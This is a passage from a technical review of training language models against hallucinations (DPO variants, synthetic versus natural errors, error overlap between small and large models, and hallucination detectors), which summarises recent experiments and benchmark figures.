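At the start of training the weight is 0.99995, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO, so the margin only doubles the first step. The margin matters more later, because in plain DPO the weight falls to 0.1 when Δ reaches 22, while with the margin it is still 0.5 when Δ reaches 100. By then training has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>, or about 1.65 per token if each answer has 200 tokens. Until that point, training keeps widening the gap in pairs that the target already separates well.

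This also explains why the exact value of λ matters little once it is large. With β at 0.1, the starting weight is 0.73 for a λ of 10, 0.88 for 20 and 0.993 for 50, and it can't exceed 1. Chaduvula and colleagues found similar performance for any λ between 50 and 100. A weight that barely changes carries a risk, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight from DPO altogether, the model repeated words. Nothing similar appears in the F-DPO results, perhaps because the learning rate was low and more than half of the pairs kept the ordinary weight.

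The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Plain DPO used the same data without swapped labels or a margin.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
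| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

F-DPO beat plain DPO on every model, and on Qwen3-8B it cut the rate to a fifth of what it was before training. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, the rise amounts to nine answers and could be chance.

Plain DPO is a weak baseline, since it rewards the false answer in every reversed pair. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping those labels lowered the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%. The margin alone lowered it to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. The margin may have worked without swapping because it nearly eliminates the influence of the reversed pairs, where *d* is −1 and the starting weight drops to about 0.00005. For Gemma-2-9B, the margin added no improvement, and plain DPO with swapped labels gave the lowest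 rate, 6.4%.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the target model could have learned to match GPT-4o-mini's scoring habits as well as to be factual. The labelling prompt defined an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify, which covers much more than false statements. The grading prompt was more lenient, but the grades still reflected qualities other than factuality. For example, when a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the plain DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1 and the F-DPO model's partial refusal a 9.

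Results on two further tests were mixed. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2% and SFT on factual answers lowered it to 39.3%. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, with GPT-4o-mini again as the judge, the gains mostly disappeared. F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 1.7% to 3.0%. The rate fell for four of the other models and rose by 0.1 points for two. Before training, Qwen3-8B's rate had been 42.4% on the earlier set of prompts, so much of that high rate must come from those prompts or how they were scored, and the large improvement may be just as specific to them.

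Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected answers had injected errors, and they didn't train a version without those errors. Their experiments support correcting the labels and weighting true-over-false pairs more heavily, but don't show what the injected errors contributed.

### How much of the text to change

Lakara and colleagues varied the errors they injected into summaries of news articles. They first replaced names and similar details in a correct summary with what their prompt calls "a close but different value". They then had Llama-3.1-8B rephrase some sentences and add details that the article didn't support. The model rephrased one sentence in light injection and between half and all of them in heavy injection.

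They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each version with DPO and measured the share of statements in its summaries that the article supported:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Supported statements |
|---|---|
| None (apparently SFT only) | 0.73 |
| Details replaced | 0.71 |
| Details replaced, light rephrasing | 0.77 |
| Details replaced, heavy rephrasing | 0.71 |
| Details replaced, both levels of rephrasing | 0.74 |

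Only light rephrasing clearly beat training without false summaries. Lakara and colleagues think that heavy rephrasing changes the summary's style, so the target learns to prefer the chosen summary's style instead of its faithfulness. This fits what happens when different models write the two answers in a pair. Another possible reason is that the rephrasing prompt has no instruction to add falsehoods. It invites "relevant details or insights", some of which may be harmless, and a heavily rephrased summary contains more of them.

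The ranking is tentative, because the 0.77 comes with a spread of ±0.04 and a more detailed table in the paper puts SFT at 0.75. Larger models gained less from the false summaries:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| SFT on correct summaries | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| DPO with light injection | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Compared with SFT, DPO removed about 15% of the unsupported statements at 0.5 billion parameters, 12% at 1.5 billion and, to two decimal places, none at 3 or 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was already at 0.96 and had little room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain why the proportion of errors removed also fell. The errors that remain in a better model may be of a kind that replacing names and adding loose details doesn't imitate.

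Using more false summaries per article didn't help either. Lakara and colleagues paired each correct summary with three false ones of increasing severity and tried several ways of combining them in the loss. On faithfulness, no version beat DPO with a single rejected summary, although one tied with it at 3 billion parameters.

### Whether the false answers add anything

Developers can skip the false answers if the correct ones produce all of the improvement. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than anyone else here, though with computer code. Code editors suggest text for a gap in a file, using the code before and after it, and small models often fill the gap with a function or variable that doesn't exist. The researchers took gaps from public code in eight programming languages and used the original code as the correct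 answer. They then had GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 write false completions, each with one of four errors: an invented method, an invented parameter, an undefined variable or a fictitious import.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 of these gaps. SFT used only the correct completions, while DPO and ORPO used both halves of each pair. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, combines SFT and a preference term in a single loss, which *RainbowPO* (2024) writes as

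$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln p(y_w) + \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \ln \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)\right].
$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and λ weights the preference term. The method uses no reference model. Hong and colleagues, who devised it, chose odds over a plain ratio of probabilities because odds suppress the rejected answer more mildly when SFT happens at the same time.

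ORPO has no reference model, so its loss depends on how likely the rejected answer is now. The preference term pushes down the rejected answer's logit with a weight of one minus the σ in the formula. For the target that gives Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.60 and Perth 0.01, that weight is 0.78 if the rejected answer is Sydney and 0.02 if it is Perth, whereas DPO starts at 0.5 for both. ORPO therefore largely ignores errors that already have a low probability under the target, leaving SFT on the correct answer.

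The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps to fill in code written in seven programming languages. The table shows how often the model's completion exactly matched the original code, both in full and after being cut to the same number of lines as the original.

| Training | 3B, as written | 3B, cut | 7B, as written | 7B, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT on correct completions | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
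| ORPO on pairs | 59.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO on pairs | 13.3% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 18.8 points without using any false completions. About a third of that gain came from learning where to stop, since cutting the untrained model's output to length raises its score by 5.9 points. ORPO added 0.7 points to the SFT score, or about 14 more correct completions. On eight other tests of code completion, ORPO scored higher than SFT on three and lower on five. The false completions therefore added very little to the gain from training on correct ones.

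SFT may work unusually well on code because the surrounding file often determines the right completion, much as an article determines what belongs in its summary, so the target can learn to use the information in front of it. PopQA instead requires the target to recall facts from memory, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments on it, adding rejected answers clearly improved on training with the true facts alone. Those rejected answers were also the target's own errors, whereas Erfanian and colleagues used errors written by GPT models and don't report how often Qwen2.5-Coder would make them.

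### Why DPO collapsed on code

DPO left both models far worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to DPO not teaching a model to stop at the end of the gap, so the model keeps writing and the completion no longer matches. In their results on Delulu, the extra text accounts for only a small part of the problem. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 points lower with DPO than with SFT, and cutting the extra lines recovered only 1.6 of those points.

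The model did overrun, and cutting its output raised the average similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62, where 1 is identical. The remaining code was still usually wrong, and it was less similar to the correct code than the untrained model's output after the same cut (0.77). Cutting by lines misses extra text on the last line, so the overrun may account for somewhat more than 1.6 points. The overrun clearly matters more on other tests. When the gap was a random stretch of Python code, cutting raised DPO's score from 8.7% to 21.3%.

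Another explanation is that the two completions were too alike. They often differ in a single name, so likelihood displacement may have made the correct completion less likely as well. The squeezing effect could do further damage if the false names were already improbable. ORPO's SFT term keeps raising the likelihood of the correct completion, which would explain why the same pairs did no harm under ORPO. A simpler possibility is that the DPO run was badly tuned; Erfanian and colleagues don't report its β or learning rate. They also didn't try adding a likelihood term for the correct completion to DPO, which would help separate these explanations.

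### Convincing and unconvincing errors

Erfanian and colleagues measured how obvious the written errors were by showing each false completion to three smaller GPT models without saying that it might be false. The models unanimously accepted 57% of the completions and unanimously rejected fewer than 5%. Invented imports were the most convincing, with 84% accepted by all three models, because a file alone doesn't show whether a package exists.

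They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 gaps of each difficulty. It scored 32.7% on Delulu with the easy ones, where the false completion had fooled at most one judge, 37.4% with the medium ones and 37.7% with the hard ones. These runs used SFT on the correct completions and never trained the model on the false ones, so they don't show that harder errors make better training data. They show at most that gaps are good to train on when a strong model can write convincing errors for them.

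Even that is uncertain. With 16,589 gaps of each difficulty, the three scores were within a point of one another. All three of the smaller runs ended below the untrained model's 42.9%, and another run on 5,000 gaps drawn at random scored 18.7%. A random sample contains mostly hard gaps, so that run should have scored about as well as the run on hard gaps. Something other than difficulty evidently changed these scores by far more than five points.

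High acceptance by judges can also mean that a completion isn't false. The prompt for invented methods asked for a name that did not appear in the surrounding code, but that name may exist elsewhere in the project or in a library, and nobody ran the code to check. Pandit and colleagues' results are still better evidence for difficulty, because their models trained on the false answers, though only to classify them.

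### What makes a written error useful

The main advantage of errors written on purpose is that they can stay close to the correct text, which leaves few stylistic cues. Lakara and colleagues got better results with small changes, although the difference was within the margin of noise. The code experiment shows that relying on closeness is risky with plain DPO. When two answers are nearly identical, adding a loss term that keeps the correct answer likely is a sensible precaution.

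Matching the style takes care even when the change is small. Early versions of Erfanian and colleagues' data contained invented names that began with "Fake" or "Bogus", which a model can learn to avoid without becoming more accurate. The researchers had to instruct the generators to keep the names plausible. When a model rewrites the whole answer, as in Chaduvula and colleagues' work, its own style is more likely to show in the false version. A developer could check for this with a formatting classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used.

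Training against different kinds of error helps. Cao and Wang's BART scored 51.05 on CNN/DailyMail when trained against either swapped names or its own low-confidence summaries alone, and 51.32 when trained against both. The 0.27 gain is small, but larger than the 0.11 that either had added to SFT. Lakara and colleagues also got better results with replaced details and light rephrasing together than with replaced details alone, but saw no benefit from using several increasingly distorted versions of the same summary. Erfanian and colleagues used three generators because each tended to make different errors, such as inventing decorators (labels that modify a function) for a particular framework, but they don't report whether this helped.

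An error can have all of these qualities and still be one the target model wouldn't make. One way to combine them with natural mistakes is to remove a detail from a correct answer and let a model guess it. Given "The capital of Australia is ___", a small generator might write "Sydney" without being asked for an error, and the rest of the sentence would match the correct answer. Cao and Wang's gap-filling method works much like this, and on XSum it did as well as using BART's own errors. But BART filled the gaps and was also one of the two models they trained, so the result doesn't show how well a much smaller model's guesses would work.

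## Whether small models' errors resemble those of large deployed systems

A much smaller model can make fluent, false guesses that a large model would not make. This matters to developers who want to train a large model against its likely errors, and to researchers who study hallucination in small models because the large systems people use are closed or expensive to run. Most relevant studies compare models much closer in size than a half-billion-parameter generator and a commercial chatbot, so part of the answer is extrapolation.

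### Three tests of likeness

Two models' errors can be alike in three ways. The models can miss the same questions, give the same false answer to a question both miss, or make the same type of error, such as a wrong date or an invented name. Errors that are alike in one of these ways may differ in the others.

In an invented example, a large model and three small ones write one sentence about each of the same 100 people, with at most one error per sentence. The large model is wrong about 20 people and each small model about 50.

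| Compared with the large model | Small model A | Small model B | Small model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People both models get wrong | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, same false statement | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Of these, same type of error | 5 | 8 | 9 |

If errors fell at random, each small model would be expected to make errors about 10 of the same people as the large model (20% of 50). Model A makes errors about nearly all the people the large model gets wrong, but its false statements are different. Model B's errors coincide with the large model's no more often than chance predicts, but when both are wrong about the same person, they usually make the same false statement. Model C might give a wrong birth year for every person whose birth year the large model gets wrong, but almost never the same wrong year.

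A standard measure called error consistency looks only at which questions the models miss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, write it as

$$
k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),
$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. Model A and the large model are both right about 48 people and both wrong about 18, so *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.66, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.5 and *k* is 0.32. For models B and C, *k* is zero. The measure cannot tell B from C, although B would be a far better source of the large model's falsehoods.

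Goel and colleagues therefore propose a replacement for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA. It keeps the same formula but defines agreement as the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. To calculate expected agreement, CAPA assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

On a four-option question about Australia's capital, a large model might give Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.60, Perth 0.01 and Melbourne 0.09, while a small model gives Canberra 0.20, Sydney 0.60, and Perth and Melbourne 0.10 each. Their agreement is 0.43, against an expected 0.25, so CAPA is 0.24. If a second small model has the same probabilities as the first but with Sydney and Perth swapped, its agreement with the large model is about 0.14 and CAPA is −0.15, even though the two small models are equally accurate.

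The kind of resemblance that matters depends on what the training is for. Training a target model to stop saying "Sydney" requires "Sydney" as the rejected answer. Teaching a broader habit, such as not inventing dates, might require only the same type of error. Overlap in which questions the two models miss is least useful when the chosen answer is a fact, because the small model's falsehood may be one the target rarely states. It is more useful when the chosen answer is "I don't know", because the pair then marks a question on which the target should abstain.

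Even if a small model and a large deployed system often give the same false answer when both are wrong, many of the small model's errors will be ones the large system doesn't make. If the large system is wrong on 10% of questions and the small model on 60%, at most a sixth of the small model's errors can be on questions that both get wrong. If the two models give the same false answer to 60% of those questions, the large system shares at most one in ten of the small model's errors. This share falls further as the large system improves.

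### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest direct measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both had missed.

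When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every Hugging Face pair agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the Helm pairs. Two Llama models that share much of their training chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed.

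Agreement falls as the gap in size grows, though not by much. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a pair's agreement from its features, and the one for the Hugging Face models includes size:

| Feature of the pair | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points |
| Size gap larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 points |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 points |
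| One more accurate, the other less, by one standard deviation | −2.2 points |

When two models are both wrong, the predicted rate at which they give the same wrong answer is 39.8% for an average pair with different developers and architectures. The rate falls to about 35% if one model is accurate, the other is weak, and their size gap is one standard deviation above average. If such a pair shares a developer and architecture, the predicted rate is about 50%. This supports choosing a small generator from the target's own family, at least for finding shared falsehoods.

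The prediction may not hold for very small models. Kim and colleagues began with the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, and a half-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have been among them. The features also explain only about a third of the variation between pairs of models. In addition, as a model's wrong answers approach random guesses, its agreement with any other model must approach chance. The weakest model on Helm, OLMo-7B, scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

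Accuracy seems to matter more than size. On Helm, the regression predicts 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 58% if one is instead one standard deviation below average. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The errors of large commercial systems should therefore resemble one another more than they resemble those of a small generator.

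In a newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, it overstates how often pairs of models agree. If 87% of the failing models chose one option and the rest chose another, two picked at random would agree about 77% of the time, which is still high.

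On the same benchmark, shared errors made a majority vote of 15 models less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. This suggests that sampling preference data from several small generators adds less variety of error than you would expect from their number. It may still help with style, which was the reason Curci and colleagues gave for using nine.

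All of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, whose writers choose wrong options that look tempting. A model writing freely isn't given options, so two models that would both pick "Sydney" from a list of four cities might write different false details in a biography. Agreement on errors is probably lower in free-form text, but so is the agreement expected by chance, which is close to zero for a birthday or a name.

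### Invented facts that models agree on

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to hallucination by asking models about things that do not exist. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and marked one option as correct, and another model then had to answer it. For example, GPT-4o wrote a question about which celestial event heralds a sage's return in the scriptures of the "Zorban faith". The options included an eclipse of twin moons and the rising of a blue comet.

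Thirteen models wrote 8,840 such questions on 17 subjects and answered one another's. For half of the questions, the writing model first composed a paragraph about its invented concept. The answering models never saw these paragraphs, but they picked the marked option 86% of the time on these questions, compared with 54% on the others and 25% for guessing. Both rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph.

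Some of this agreement comes from clues in the wording. For most of the writing models, the marked option was the longest in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. But always choosing the longest option would not reach 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers themselves.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B picked the marked options about as often as the larger models did, with or without chat training. Most older models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, stayed at or just above chance. Size cannot explain why a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded where a 20-billion-parameter one failed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training text. If so, a developer who wants errors like those of large deployed systems would do better with a recent small model than with an older one of any size.

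The experiment is limited evidence on this question because it included no recent model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and because picking another model's invention from four options is easier than producing it unprompted. It shows that models treat similar inventions as plausible, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to produce the same false answers.

### Shared errors escape a judge that relies on memory

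Shared errors also complicate labelling, because a model used as a judge marks a false answer as correct if it makes the same error. When Kim and colleagues had models grade one another without an answer key, each judge overrated the models less accurate than itself.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with nine judges and free-form answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across judges, a model's score correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average, and a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

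This excludes the errors that a developer wants among the rejected answers. Suppose the large model in the invented table checks model B's 50 false sentences from memory. It rejects the 42 that it would not have written and passes the eight that it would. The rejected answers then contain none of the large model's own falsehoods, and some of those falsehoods may end up in chosen answers. Checking the sentences against a reference answer or a retrieved document avoids this problem, which is one more reason not to let a model related to the target label the data without one.

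Similarity between models is not always an advantage. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more, presumably because the weak model knew things that the strong one did not. Those strong models were learning to imitate the weak models' answers. When the answers are examples to reject, a developer wants the two models' mistakes to overlap, so a weak model that is a good teacher may be a poor source of errors.

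### What detectors can and cannot show

People who build hallucination detectors face a related problem, because they often have to train on one source of errors and test on another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks, sort the sources into three groups:

- **Natural errors** occur when a model does its intended task and someone labels the mistakes afterwards.
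- **Semi-natural errors** are genuine mistakes made under conditions that encourage them, such as a question whose supporting text the developer has withheld.
- **Synthetic errors** are ones that a person, rule or model puts in on purpose.

A small model's sampled errors are natural for that model. As a substitute for a large system's errors, though, they are closer to semi-natural, because the mistakes are genuine but the developer chose a weak model to get more of them. Belikova and Rykov warn that semi-natural data overrepresent the failures that the chosen condition produces. With a small model, those would be failures caused by missing knowledge.

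The review also explains why the third test of likeness is hard to run. Many benchmarks label an answer only as hallucinated or not, so a contradiction, an unsupported addition and a swapped name all get the same label. Others use detailed categories, but these differ between benchmarks. FRANK, a benchmark for summaries, separates errors about who did something from errors about when or where. FAVA-Bench has categories for invented and unverifiable statements. Two models could therefore appear to make the same types of error under one scheme but not under another.

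Belikova and Rykov conclude that a detector's performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. In a study of machine translation, *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) cite Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations, which include endless repetition and text with no connection to the source. Their own detector, trained on corrupted translations from Sinhala, identified bad sentences in held-out synthetic data with an area under the curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. When they ran it on eight real translation systems, the share of sentences it flagged varied tenfold. One cannot tell from the alarm rates alone how much of that variation comes from the systems' errors and how much from false alarms.

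Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, used synthetic errors because the text that language models had produced for a travel company contained too few hallucinations to study. They asked GPT-4o to alter a fact, such as a booking's price, or to add one that the source did not mention. Fine-tuning a 184-million-parameter detector on such errors made it more accurate, but the test errors also came from GPT-4o and the same kind of instructions. The result does not show how well the detector would work on real errors from the production systems.

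TrueTeacher, an earlier project by Gekhman and colleagues, is closer to the use of small generators because its training summaries came from T5 models of several sizes. A language model then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Jing and colleagues report that training on this kind of data improved several detectors. Natural errors from small models can therefore teach a detector something general about inconsistency.

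The detector in TrueBrief, discussed earlier for its summarisation training, seems at first to link small and large models more directly. Lakara and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on summaries by much larger models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B. They recorded how each word's probability changed across the small model's layers and how much the model attended to the source, then trained a simple classifier on those signals. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.39, or 0.44 after they fine-tuned the small model for faithful summaries. GPT-4-turbo reached 0.47 with prompting alone.

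These scores are modest. Two methods in the same comparison caught about nine in ten of the bad summaries with a precision of 0.23, which suggests that a little under a quarter of the summaries were bad. Flagging every summary would then score about 0.37. More importantly, the classifier was trained on labelled output from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two large Llama models, not on a small model's errors. The experiment shows that a small model's internal activity changes somewhat when it processes a large model's mistakes, but it does not show that the small model makes similar ones.

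Detectors of this kind also transfer badly between models. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on one model's internal activity and tested them on another's. The wider study used models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers scored between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. Using relations between words instead of the raw activity raised the scores to between 0.62 and 0.67.

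The near-chance scores are not evidence that the models make different errors, because two networks can store the same information in different internal coordinates. A classifier that has learned one set of coordinates fails on the other. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, does not depend on these coordinates, and it scored about 0.75 in the same comparison.

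Success at detection would not prove success at training, because a preference pair works best with an error that the target model is likely to make, as the four-answer example showed. A detector needs only errors that are recognisably false. If it compares claims with a source, it can flag "Perth" as easily as "Sydney", whichever the target would have said. Transfer between detectors is therefore evidence about the type of error at most.

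### What large systems get wrong in 2026

Current systems make fewer plain factual errors than the models in most of these studies, though published rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The result, dated 7 November 2026, was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

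The article gives the 4.2% rate without its denominator. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. If the rate is a share of all questions, the model gets 4.2 wrong and declines about 46. If it is a share of the questions not answered correctly, the model gets 2.1 wrong and declines about 48. In both cases, the model declines most of the questions it does not answer correctly. A small generator that answers every question behaves very differently, even if both models give the same wrong answers to the few questions they both get wrong.

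The figures also go out of date quickly. Voss cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which used data from the same benchmark and put the best of 25 models, Grok 4.2, at roughly 22%. If the two figures are comparable, both the scores and any match between a small model's errors and a large system's should be reported with a date.

Voss cites error rates for summaries from a leaderboard by the company Vectara, updated in July 2026: 7% for GPT 5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are presumably the percentages of summaries that contain an unsupported claim. Lakara and colleagues found errors in 5% of the statements in summaries by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the percentage of its summaries with an error would be higher than 5%.

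Some of the most damaging errors are invented sources. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers cited 15 nonexistent cases and submitted eight false quotations. The rate of such errors is unknown because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. Real sources can also be a problem. Voss describes research by First Page Sage, published on 13 October 2026, in which the three lowest-ranked platforms erred more often in their citations than in their answers overall.

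The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found subtler problems. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics, such as voter ID and asylum support. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated facts as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a few cases, a chatbot also gave materially different answers to the same question at different times.

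Systems that act through external tools can fail in further ways, such as inventing a tool or misreading a tool's output. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test around 296 tools. Each request needs a particular tool that the model does not have. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is always to say that the task is impossible. Each rate is the share of these requests on which the model instead made something up or misused the tool it had.

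| Model | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Same model, trained to use tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Same model, trained to reason before using tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

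These models date from 2025 or earlier and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their rates are weak evidence about those systems. But the two Qwen3 sizes provide some evidence on whether small and large models make similar errors. With reasoning off and no tool available, they differ by about three responses out of 296. Training method affects the rates far more than size does here, and even reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without tools, raised Qwen2.5-7B's rates.

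Models with similar rates can still make different errors. Nobody has reported whether the two Qwen3 models failed on the same requests or invented the same tools. DPO lowered the rates in this study, but the model also became much worse at its intended tasks.

### Which failures a small model can imitate

A small model that answers short questions from memory can reproduce only some of these failures. The last column below is an inference from how each failure arises, because no study has tested the whole list.

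| Failure of a large system | Can a small model answering from memory produce it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong date or figure | Yes, though often a different wrong one |
| Invented person, court case or publication | Yes, though rarely the same invention |
| Outdated fact presented as current | Partly, depending on when its training data end |
| A local rule presented as universal | Yes, if the prompt raises such rules |
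| Different answers on different days | Only across repeated samples, not in a single pair |
| Invented tool or tool result | Yes, if the prompt describes a setting with tools |
| Misread search result or citation that does not support the claim | No, because there is no document to misread |
| Error built up over several turns | No, because there are no earlier turns |

The obstacle in the last two rows is the set-up more than the model's size. A small model with documents in its prompt produces many misreadings, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did in its summaries. These may be cruder than a large system's, so a developer would need to compare the two by type, for instance by counting how many errors contradict the source and how many add information that isn't in it.

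Small and large models may also differ in which outdated facts they give. A small model whose training data end in 2024 will give the 2024 answer to a question about a benefit or a tax rate. A large system with newer data may be wrong only about changes from the past few months. Both errors count as outdated, but training the large system to reject an old figure it no longer gives would do little to correct its own errors.

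Errors that develop over several turns are the hardest for a small model to reproduce. Belikova and Rykov describe how one unsupported statement can pass into a system's memory, or to another AI agent, and become the basis for later steps. The final error depends on everything the system wrote before it, so a small model that starts from a fresh prompt will seldom make the same one.

A partial solution is to cut off a large system's transcript just before an error and have the small model write the next step. The small model would then have the same search results and earlier mistakes in its context. It could still make different errors, so the developer would have to check whether the large system ever makes the same false statement. This check requires only the large system's answers, not its probabilities, so it also works for closed systems.
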